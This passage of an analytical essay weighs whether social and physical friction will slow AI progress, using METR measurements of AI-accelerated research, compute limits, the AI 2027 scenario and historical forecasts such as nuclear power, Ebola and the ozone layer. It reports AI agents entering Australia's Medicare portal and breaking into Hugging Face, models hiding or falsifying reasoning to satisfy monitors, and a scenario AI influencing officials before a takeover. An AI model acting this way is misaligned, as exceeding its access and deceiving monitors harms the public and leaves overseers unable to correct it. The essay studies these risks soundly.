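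Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR also measured its doubling on tasks with clear answers, so the two findings are compatible. If open-ended judgement is a large part of AI research and improves slowly, the acceleration should level off.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that it had observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop AI research from accelerating further. In his reading, progress is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment.

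But a doubling of research speed is weak evidence of how much of the work can't speed up. If 10% of research can't, the rest has to run 2.25 times faster to double the total pace, and if 45% can't, the rest has to run 11 times faster. Both are believable in a company where AI writes nearly all the code. In the first case research could eventually go up to 10 times faster, while in the second it is already close to its ceiling of 2.2 times the original pace. A bottleneck of this kind would be hard to notice until the company had almost reached it. If the pace ever reaches four times the original, the fixed share must be below 25%, which rules out the more reassuring cases where a larger share would have kept research from getting that fast.

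The speed of research also matters because some rules take effect when it reaches a set level. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed their early warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

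In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and that the private version of the report called it plausible that the company had exceeded 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A government that tied a legal duty to this threshold would be relying on a figure that the company calculates and outsiders mostly can't check.

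### Chips, power and construction

Computing power is the main bottleneck within an AI developer that outsiders can influence. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where labour includes work by AI. Under this equation, a company needs 3.5 times as much labour to double its pace without more chips. Fifty times the labour makes the pace about 8.6 times as fast, close to the 8.5 in the earlier example.

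The two formulas give increasingly different results at higher numbers. If a fixed tenth of the work cannot be sped up, research can never go more than 10 times faster. Greenblatt's equation has no ceiling, and a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about 45 times faster. Judging whether an intelligence explosion is possible would require knowing which formula is closer to the truth, and a doubling is too small a change to show that.

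Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80%, because so much of it came from growth in computing for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation, but that is separate from computing for experiments. One could reply that AI deserves some credit for this growth too, since making researchers faster gave Anthropic more reason to buy chips for their experiments. This hardly matters for a regulator, because if Tadepalli is right, a limit on research computing would slow a company down even while its AI kept improving.

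The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly, though more slowly than before. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to that work.

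Electricity and construction also add delays. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. But a company with enough money can sometimes avoid the wait. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, and ran gas turbines on site because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time. Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation by September 2026, at an estimated 946 megawatts.

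Suppose permits, power shortages and local opposition stopped all growth in a developer's research computing for a year, when it would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold. On Greenblatt's equation, research at the end of that year would go about two thirds as fast as it would have without the freeze. If the company's AI researchers also run on those chips, the freeze would limit labour too, and the pace could be as low as 40% of what it would have been. That is a substantial delay, but it requires a complete freeze. Ordinary friction has so far only slowed growth, and a company short of chips can move some from serving customers to research.

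### When the danger is inside the company

*AI 2027* includes friction in drug approval as well as the Pentagon's slow procurement. It removes friction from manufacturing, where America and China create special economic zones so that a robot economy can grow without the usual red tape. These examples all concern the use of AI outside the laboratory.

The story also includes friction inside the laboratory, which its critics sometimes overlook. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 excellent programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its research goes only four times faster. By Amdahl's formula, that is the result if about 22% of the work doesn't speed up at all. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking 50 times as fast as people, and research goes 50 times faster. It would go faster still if there were more computing power for experiments.

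Amdahl's formula allows a 50-fold gain only if the fixed share is below 2%, so almost everything that could not be sped up in March would have to become faster within six months. The gain is easier to reach under Greenblatt's equation. With no extra chips, it needs about 1,200 times as much labour, and 300,000 fast copies do the work of 15 million people, or 3,000 times the staff of a company with 5,000 researchers. The scenario is therefore plausible under one reasonable model of research and nearly impossible under another. The CRUX result supports pessimism about automation, but there is also evidence for the optimists in the rise from under 1% to 26% of research led by Claude.

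The incidents of 2026 are hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim that harm comes from deployment. No hospital, regulator or customer had decided to adopt the internal OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. Narayanan and Kapoor could call this a kind of deployment, since somebody gave the agent a task and internet access, but most of the friction they describe doesn't apply here because only the developer had to approve it.

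But an AI needs much more than one breach to gain lasting control. It needs money, chips, people who follow its advice, and eventually machines that can run without people, so friction outside the company matters again at that stage. In the race ending, more than two years pass between the probable loss of control in December 2027 and the AI's attack, mostly because building a robot economy takes time even without red tape. Slower permits could lengthen that period. But the extra time would help only if somebody noticed the danger and still had the power to act, and in the story the AI already influences the officials who would have to act.

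In the Asterisk essay, both groups agree that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and they call for information about capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly. Kapoor and colleagues have since moved closer to the AI Futures Project about what to monitor. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called the speed of progress in AI methods "not directly relevant" to its impacts. A year and a half later, the new organisation's first research question is how to measure progress towards AI that improves itself.

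Slow adoption can make that kind of progress harder for the public to see. A voter judges AI by what it does at her doctor's surgery and her office, where friction is greatest. If AI changes those places slowly while research at AI developers goes two or four times faster, she will have less reason to demand a response when it would be most useful.

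## What happened to past forecasts that left out social response?

Forecasters have often overestimated how far a contested technology would spread, or how bad a foreseen disaster would be. The evidence that they forgot people would react, and that AI forecasters may be repeating the mistake, is weaker than the best-known examples suggest. Some forecasts failed mainly because of costs or weak demand, and others openly assumed that nobody would respond. In a few cases, people responded worse than experts had expected.

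### Nuclear power

In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) forecast that the world would most likely have 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, and 5,300 at most. (A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt.) The US Atomic Energy Commission expected 2,450 to 3,950 gigawatts worldwide, including 850 to 1,400 in the United States. Both forecasts appear in Goodman and Krymm's 1975 article, *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*.

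The real total in 2000 was about 350 gigawatts, including about 98 in the United States. It has hardly grown since. *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007) gives 370 gigawatts for the end of 2006, and Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* (2025) gives 377 for the end of 2024.

Goodman and Krymm listed public attitudes, licensing and government commitment among the constraints, and said several constraints could not yet be quantified. For their maximum figure, they assumed that every constraint specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years. Their "most likely" figure was about a third lower, which gives a rough idea of how much they allowed for such constraints. They would have had to cut the maximum by 93% to match what happened.

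Much of the error, however, came from overestimating the world's total generating capacity. The forecast put nuclear at close to 40% of that capacity, which implies a total of about 9,000 gigawatts. The actual total in 2000 was about 3,400, and nuclear made up about a tenth of it. Total capacity was therefore about 2.6 times smaller than the forecast implied, and nuclear's share was about 4 times smaller, which together produce the tenfold error. Opposition to reactors can't explain the shortfall in total capacity, which came from slower economic growth and more efficient use of energy after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

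The second part is harder to divide. Opponents stopped some reactors. Austrians voted in 1978 not to switch on a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and the Shoreham plant on Long Island never operated commercially because local governments refused to cooperate on evacuation plans. But each of these plants had less than one gigawatt of capacity, and opponents had a larger effect through the courts and regulators. In 1971, for example, a group fighting the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a ruling that forced the Atomic Energy Commission to carry out full environmental reviews, which made reactors slower and more expensive to build.

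Costs and weak demand were hurting the nuclear industry before the famous accidents. American utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and new orders had stopped by the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Juhn and Kupitz, in *Nuclear power beyond Chernobyl*, describe a worldwide slowdown in the ten years after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, but by then the forecasts for 2000 were already far out of reach.

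Forecasts were far too high even in France, where the government pushed ahead with reactors despite protests and opponents mostly failed to stop them. According to the energy group Global Chance, official reports projected 158 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, 2.5 times the 63 or so that France ended up with. Most of the error came from overestimating demand, since a 1973 report had put French electricity use in 2000 about 75% too high.

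The American nuclear forecast was 9 to 14 times too high. Opposition and regulation may explain much of the difference between the two countries, but America also had cheap coal and dozens of separate utilities, which often ordered different reactor designs. Social response was probably a substantial cause of the nuclear shortfall, but probably not the main one.

Forecasts of nuclear capacity also followed the mood of their time. In 1962, American forecasters expected the country to have 40 gigawatts in 1980. By 1971 they expected 151, and in 1974 they still expected 102. The actual figure was about 52, so the oldest forecast was the closest of the three. Nuclear Engineering International reports that later US government projections for 2000 were generally too low for nuclear power, even as late as 1999, but too high for oil, gas and hydropower.

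### Supersonic airliners

Forecasts for supersonic passenger planes were even further off. According to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, experts at a 1967 airline industry conference predicted a market for 1,250 of them between 1972 and 1978. One of Concorde's two makers expected to sell at least 250. Boeing made its new 747 wide enough for two rows of shipping containers because it expected passengers to switch to faster planes. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French state airlines. The Soviet Union's rival plane carried passengers for less than a year.

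The American forecasts for supersonic airliners left out public objections to sonic booms, which officials had already measured. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, reports that more than 15,000 people complained and almost 5,000 filed damage claims. At the end, 73% of those polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, while about a quarter did not. The FAA still continued to base many of its market estimates on supersonic flights over land. In 1968 the director of the supersonic transport project said people would come to accept the boom.

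In 1967 William Shurcliff, who worked at a Harvard and MIT physics laboratory, co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. He ran it mostly on evenings and weekends, and it grew to about 4,000 members. He sent newspapers maps of the "bang zones" under likely flight paths. As late as 1969, Congress approved money for an American supersonic airliner by wide margins, but by 1970 the plane had become an election issue. In March 1971 the House voted 217 to 203 to end the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

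This campaign probably explains only part of the gap. OTA's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, a 1980 report by the office that advised Congress on technology, says that losing the overland routes removed about a third of the trips behind the original American market estimates. If the same share applied to the 1967 forecast, it would fall from 1,250 planes to about 830, which still leaves more than 800 that airlines didn't buy.

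Poor economics explains most of the rest. A 1963 study for the FAA found no direct economic justification for the American programme. An expert witness told Congress that the plane would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a 747. Britain and France spent over $4 billion building Concorde despite the protests, but no airline outside their control bought one. The campaign was probably decisive in Washington, where the votes were close, but it stopped a plane that would likely have lost money anyway. OTA judged that the technology of the time would have produced, at best, an "economically and environmentally marginal" plane.

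The ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted 53 years. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) traces it to opinion surveys about noise. In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing it with a noise standard (Maharishi, 2026; Revell, 2026, *'Lightning speed'*). A ban that rests on one specific harm can end when engineers reduce that harm.

### Solar power

Official forecasts of solar power made the opposite error. In 2010 the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich countries on energy, projected about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2024. The world reached that level around the beginning of 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had about 1,900 gigawatts. The agency's main scenario included policies that governments had adopted or announced, but not ones they might adopt later. Within a year, China introduced a guaranteed price for solar electricity,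 and other governments expanded their support.

Panel prices also fell by roughly 90% over the following decade. This was partly a separate cause and partly a result of subsidies, because manufacturers cut their costs as they served the mass market that subsidies had created. In 2018, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. If something similar was true after 2010, government support explains much of the forecast's error. It doesn't excuse all of the error, because the agency kept projecting roughly flat sales for years after the support had become obvious.

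Voters and governments opposed nuclear reactors and supersonic planes but paid for solar panels, so a forecaster who leaves out society's response can underestimate a technology as easily as overestimate it.

### Ebola

The clearest example of a disaster forecast that left out social response came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) estimates that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The estimate applied only if there were no additional interventions or changes in community behaviour.

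By that date the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases, roughly 1/29 of the uncorrected figure. Comparing 19,000 with 1.4 million would be unfair, because the 19,000 excludes unreported cases. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, reached about 28,600 cases.

The figure was not necessarily wrong as a conditional estimate. The CDC paper it came from, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by January 20 if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings with a low risk of transmission by late December. The outcome was much closer to this projection than to the 550,000.

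International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) quotes the agency's director, Tom Frieden, as saying that his "gut feeling" was that the response would prevent the worst case. But the article's headline said the CDC had predicted 1.4 million cases by January, leaving out the condition on which that estimate depended.

CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) credits the improvement to treatment units, home care kits, education and significant changes in behaviour. The timing suggests that behaviour mattered more than foreign aid, at least in Liberia. New cases there peaked around September, when President Obama announced his plan to send 3,000 troops. The 11 treatment centres that the American military built treated only 28 Ebola patients. By the time most of the centres opened, Liberians had changed how they buried the dead and cared for the sick. Some of the gap between forecast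 and outcome may also have come from the model, which extended August's rapid growth for another five months.

Forecasters who included official measures could still be too pessimistic. *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola*, another paper from 2014, looked at better contact tracing and infection control. It found that both would help a lot but would not halt the epidemic, and that there was no sign of a peak before the end of the year. A modeller can include measures like these, which health services carry out, and still miss the public's own caution, which is a separate response.

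### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had hope of a nuclear test ban. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful", and 15 or 20 by 1975. The number rose from four at the time to seven in 1975 and nine today. The seven include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and India, which tested one in 1974.

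The words "unless we are successful" make this a warning, though people often cite it as a failed prediction. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a test ban five months later, but it is less clear what the ban prevented, because it still allowed underground tests and a country can build a simple bomb without testing it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, as did American pressure and promises of protection, which helped persuade South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes.

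But Kennedy's figure may also have been too high to begin with. Many countries that could have built a bomb never decided to, because of the cost, opposition at home or doubts about whether it would make them safer. Sweden worked on one for years and then stopped, for a mix of these reasons. Nobody can say how many nuclear powers there would have been without the treaties, so the gap between Kennedy's 15 or 20 and the actual seven is an upper limit on how many the treaties had prevented by 1975.

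### The ozone layer

The strongest evidence that a response worked comes from the ozone layer, because scientists can calculate what would have happened without one. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would slowly destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production, and later tightened the agreement to an almost complete ban.

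In 2009 a NASA-led team under Paul Newman simulated a world without rules on CFCs and similar gases, in which production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, the ozone layer lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. In reality, the average loss outside the polar regions is only a few per cent, and scientists expect the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. The growth rate is an assumption, and companies might have switched to other gases anyway. But the chemistry is well understood, so society's response very likely accounts for most of the difference.

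The warning was far from certain when governments began to act on it. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979 and only 2–4% in 1984. Then in 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal hole over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. A few years before this warning, opponents of supersonic airliners had claimed that the planes' exhaust would wreck the ozone layer, predictions that OTA later called substantially overstated. The public could not have told in advance which of the two warnings to believe.

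### When epidemic models include caution

A standard epidemic model assumes that people carry on as normal while the disease spreads. R, the average number of people each patient infects, starts at R₀ and falls only as people become immune, so R = R₀ × s, where s is the share of people who can still catch the disease. If R₀ is 2.5, the epidemic grows until 60% of people have had the disease, and it infects about 89% before it ends.

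A model with caution adds a second reason for R to fall. When people hear of more deaths, they go out less. One simple version is

R = R₀ × s / (1 + k × d)

where d is the number of deaths per million people each day and k measures how strongly people react to them. If R is above 1, deaths rise and people become more careful. If it is below 1, deaths fall and people relax. The epidemic therefore settles near R = 1, which happens when d = (R₀ × s − 1)/k.

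In an invented example, R₀ is 2.5, almost everybody can still catch the disease, and k is 1, so one daily death per million halves people's contacts. Deaths then level off at 1.5 per million a day, or about 500 a day in a country the size of the United States, instead of coming in a single enormous wave. If people react half as strongly, the level doubles. In practice, deaths lag infections by a few weeks, so people react late and the disease comes in waves.

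When a forecast includes people's caution, the peak is much lower, but the epidemic lasts far longer because people relax as soon as it seems under control. Caution alone holds the harm at a level people will tolerate but does not eliminate it.

The most influential COVID-19 projection explicitly assumed that people would not become more cautious. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 2.2 million Americans would die in the "unlikely absence" of control measures and spontaneous changes in behaviour. About 350,000 died that year. Governments had closed businesses and told people to stay at home, so many observers credited or blamed the lockdowns for the drop in activity and infections.

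The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson tested how much the orders mattered. They used mobile phone records of visits to more than 2 million American businesses in the spring of 2020 to compare places in the same commuting area with and without local restrictions. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, but legal restrictions explained only 7 of them. The rest seemed to come from people's own choices, which followed the number of local deaths. Customers also switched from busier shops to quieter ones.

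The study's method could have missed some of the government's influence, because official warnings, school closures and news of lockdowns elsewhere would have frightened people on both sides of a county border. The study also measured shopping, which is only one of the ways people catch a disease. But a forecaster who included lockdown orders and ignored voluntary caution would have missed most of the change in behaviour that the study measured.

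### The pandemic rankings

Experts have also expected too much of society. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by how prepared they were for an epidemic. The United States came first and Britain second. By the spring of 2023, COVID-19 had killed more than 1.1 million Americans, a higher death rate than in most other rich countries. New Zealand, ranked 35th, and Vietnam, ranked 50th, had fewer than 100 deaths between them in 2020.

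The index mainly measured a country's written plans and laboratory capacity, and could not measure whether leaders would use them early or whether the public would cooperate. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* compared 177 countries and found that preparedness scores did not predict infection rates, while trust in government and in other people did. A later study in *BMJ Global Health* adjusted for age and unreported deaths and found that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths, though the United States still did much worse than its score suggested.

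Government exercises were more realistic than the rankings. In 2019 American officials rehearsed their response to a simulated influenza pandemic that killed 586,000 Americans. The exercise, called Crimson Contagion, showed them that agencies didn't know who was in charge and that supplies would run short. The conclusion of Cygnus, a British exercise in 2016, was that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Governments had mostly not fixed these faults by 2020, so it was optimistic to assume that they would do so once they knew about them.

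Many experts thought a vaccine would take at least 12 to 18 months, but Britain approved one less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A country's technical response could be faster than forecast in the same year that its political response was slower. People who count AI laws, institutes and summits as signs of safety could repeat the index's mistake, since those counts also measure the capacity to respond more than how it is used.

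### Famous failures are not a fair sample

The table lists the size of each error and how much of it a response explains. The last column involves judgement.

| Forecast | Error | How much the response explains |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear capacity in 2000 | About 10 times too high | Part of it; weak demand and costs probably explain more |
| Supersonic airliners by 1978 | About 90 times too high | About a third of the expected market; high costs explain most of the rest |
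| Solar capacity in 2024 | About 10 times too low | Much of it, because subsidies made panels cheaper |
| Ebola cases by January 2015 | About 29 times too high | Probably most of it, but the estimate assumed no response |
| Nuclear powers in 1975 | 2 to 3 times too high | Uncertain |
| Ozone loss without controls | 17% by 2020 in a later simulation, against a few per cent | Most of it |
| Pandemic preparedness | American ranking far too flattering | All of the error concerned the response |

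These seven cases are famous, and forecasts often become famous by failing spectacularly, so the five that look like good news about human foresight may not be typical.

Looking only at warnings that didn't come true, or only at disasters, can mislead us about how often people prevent disasters. Suppose experts issue 100 serious warnings. In 40 cases the danger was never real, in 20 it was real and people prevented the disaster, and in 40 the disaster happened. People prevented disaster in a third of the 60 cases where the danger was real. Someone who collects only warnings that didn't come true will find 60 of them, and may credit people with preventing 60 disasters. Someone who collects only disasters will find 40 failures and conclude that warnings are useless.

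The fact that humanity has avoided extinction so far is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a failure to prevent it.

### What systematic studies can add

Collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome avoids this problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gathered more than 80,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. He reported in 2005 that most of them did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. His finding casts doubt on the idea that forecasters typically go wrong by extending trends. A forecaster who adjusts a trend for society's likely response may do worse than one who leaves it alone, because that response is also hard to predict.

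Expertise seems to help on some subjects. In a later study, Tetlock and his colleagues checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright revisited the list in 2002, and a panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. One reason may be that most of the computing and communications inventions needed less permission from regulators and neighbours than a reactor or a supersonic plane does, but chips were also improving unusually steadily. If AI resembles other computing technologies, past overestimates of nuclear power are a poor guide to it.

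Energy forecasts are the best documented. A 2002 review by Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey found that most early forecasts of American energy use in 2000 were much too high, some by a factor of two. Nuclear Engineering International describes a US government check of its own international projections, which found that political and social upheaval in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union had made them much less accurate. The forecasters responded by presenting the projections as plausible paths rather than precise predictions, which is honest but makes them hard to prove wrong.

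None of these studies directly measures what Schubert called sleepwalk bias, because forecasters rarely wrote down what response they were assuming. Nobody can therefore tell whether they misjudged the response or something else. When Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting in 2019, he found too few clear, well-recorded forecasts over ten years or more to say how accurate people are.

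Epidemic modellers have since shown how to do better. During COVID-19, a group of American research teams called the Scenario Modeling Hub published projections under several sets of stated assumptions, such as higher or lower vaccination. The teams later checked which assumptions had come true and scored only the projections that used them. On average, the assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks, until a new variant made them obsolete. AI forecasters could copy the method by stating what they assume about regulation and public pressure. Because AI is progressing so fast, they might also have to replace their assumptions every few months.

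### What successful responses had in common

Four features recur in the cases where people averted a harm or stopped a technology. People could see or measure the harm, they had years to act, they had a substitute for what they were giving up, and only a few actors had to change. The next table compares these cases with two kinds of AI risk.

| | Visible harm | Time | Substitute | Few actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
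| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Years | Ordinary jets | Yes |
| CFCs | Yes, once scientists measured it | Over a decade | Other chemicals | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Years | Allies' protection, for some countries | Yes |
| Ebola in 2014 | Yes | Months | Safer care and burials | No |
| COVID-19 in 2020 | Partly, since people spread it without symptoms | Weeks | None until vaccines | No |
| AI taking jobs | Yes | Probably years | Partial | Few developers, many employers |
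| An AI hiding its aims | No | Possibly months | Partial | Yes, for now |

The most encouraging similarity between CFCs and AI is that both involve few major companies. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so its 1988 decision to stop making them mattered a great deal. A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they depend on even fewer chipmakers. But the best freely available models are only months behind, so this advantage may not last long.

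Substitutes are more of a problem. DuPont could sell replacement chemicals, and airlines could keep flying ordinary jets. A government that wanted to slow AI down could offer today's models and narrower tools, such as programs that design drugs. These would provide many of the benefits people want from AI, so ordinary customers might not miss the next model much. But they would not satisfy a company or an army that wants to be ahead of its rivals. Nuclear weapons posed the same problem, and the best substitute was a promise of protection from a country that had them. No government has yet offered anything similar for AI.

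Job losses look more like the successful cases in how visible they are and how much time they leave to respond. An AI that hides its aims is more like COVID-19, which spread silently, except that there might be no deaths to frighten anyone until it was too late. Ozone depletion gives some reason for hope, because it was also invisible until scientists learned to measure it. The equivalent for AI would be reliable tests for deception, which developers don't yet have.

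Ebola doesn't fit the pattern well, since millions of people had to change their behaviour within months, and they did. This was probably because each person who avoided a dangerous funeral also protected herself, whatever her neighbours did. Caution protected individuals from COVID-19 too, so it spread without orders. But refusing to use a chatbot wouldn't make a person any safer from an AI takeover. Governments and companies would have to act together, as they did to protect the ozone layer, and the voluntary caution that saved many lives in both epidemics would contribute little.

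These features come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, so they are a hypothesis about what makes a response work.

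## Could the response make the outcome worse?

A response to AI can make catastrophe more likely even when it is meant to reduce the risk. By late 2026, several sequences of events that could have this effect had begun, but nobody had shown that any of them had made an AI catastrophe more likely.

### Governments that join the race

An alarmed public may demand that the government take charge of AI, and the government may then decide that the safest course is to build advanced AI before its rivals do. It can provide money, electricity and secrecy on a scale that few companies can match. A rival government that notices will probably join the race, leaving both with less time for safety work. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. A few months later, Dan Hendrycks,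 Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that China would respond to such a project, possibly by sabotaging it.

The Cold War missile race is a useful precedent. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably about four. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. But that alarm was about a rival, and people who fear AI itself may push their government towards a treaty instead.

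A government can also weaken safeguards without taking over a company. After the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for its limits on military use, OpenAI announced within hours that it would provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say its agreement leaves the military a lot of freedom. The episode is good evidence that officials can get round one company's rules by turning to another, but it has much less to do with an AI takeover.

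On the other hand, state control could ease a race between companies at home. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can go faster by skimping on safety, and found that adding teams and increasing the enmity between them can both raise the danger. A government that merged five companies into one would reduce the number of teams but might increase the enmity, because the main remaining rival would be another state. The government could also sign a treaty, which a company can't. Whether nationalisation backfired would therefore depend on whether the country's leaders used their control to negotiate or to win the race.

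### Keeping powerful models inside the company

Regulators, journalists and customers mostly react to products. A company that expects trouble over a release can avoid it by keeping the model for its own staff, who can then use it to build the next one.

AI companies are now debating this, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions. Many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely. In internal tests, researchers have found these models difficult or impossible to control, and some models have hidden their reasoning or falsified it to satisfy monitors. Some people want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

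An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The incidents of 2026 support this, since unreleased models broke into Hugging Face and an internal agent entered the Medicare portal. The spokesperson said Anthropic's responsibility starts in training, and cited a recent model whose pretraining the company had delayed to improve security.

Internal models can also speed up research while outsiders see less of it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an August 2026 report in which Anthropic said it was using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Suppose again, as an invented example, that AI ability doubles every six months. If companies release each model three months after building it, the public uses systems about 70% as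 capable as the best ones. If they wait a year, the public's systems are only a quarter as capable, and voters are judging AI by systems far weaker than the ones the companies have.

It is less clear that outside pressure keeps the models inside the companies. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The people in Mills's article work for the companies and are reacting to how the models behave rather than to regulators or voters.

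Releasing a model also has dangers. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, and criminals can't use a model without access to it. A company with less to sell may also have less money for its next training run. As a compromise, a company could keep the full model internal and sell narrower products based on it, for example in science.

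The risk is greatest where the rules apply only when a model is released. California's AI safety law of 2025 partly avoids this by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. If officials could also inspect the models used internally, keeping them internal would be much less likely to make the outcome worse.

### Antitrust law and an agreed slowdown

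On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that subscribers get less for their money when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition.

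Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The complaint also cites the July petition in which staff said that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. Executives who read the complaint have a reason to say less in public about restraint, whether or not the plaintiffs win.

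The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. But the companies say they can't risk slowing down unless their rivals do too. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argues that the case is good for safety because AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control it through private agreements.

A safety motive may not be a good defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price on the grounds that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that a group of competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An agreement between AI companies on how fast to improve a product would be uncomfortably close to the engineers' case, though the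 companies could reply that they were agreeing on how to test dangerous systems, not on prices.

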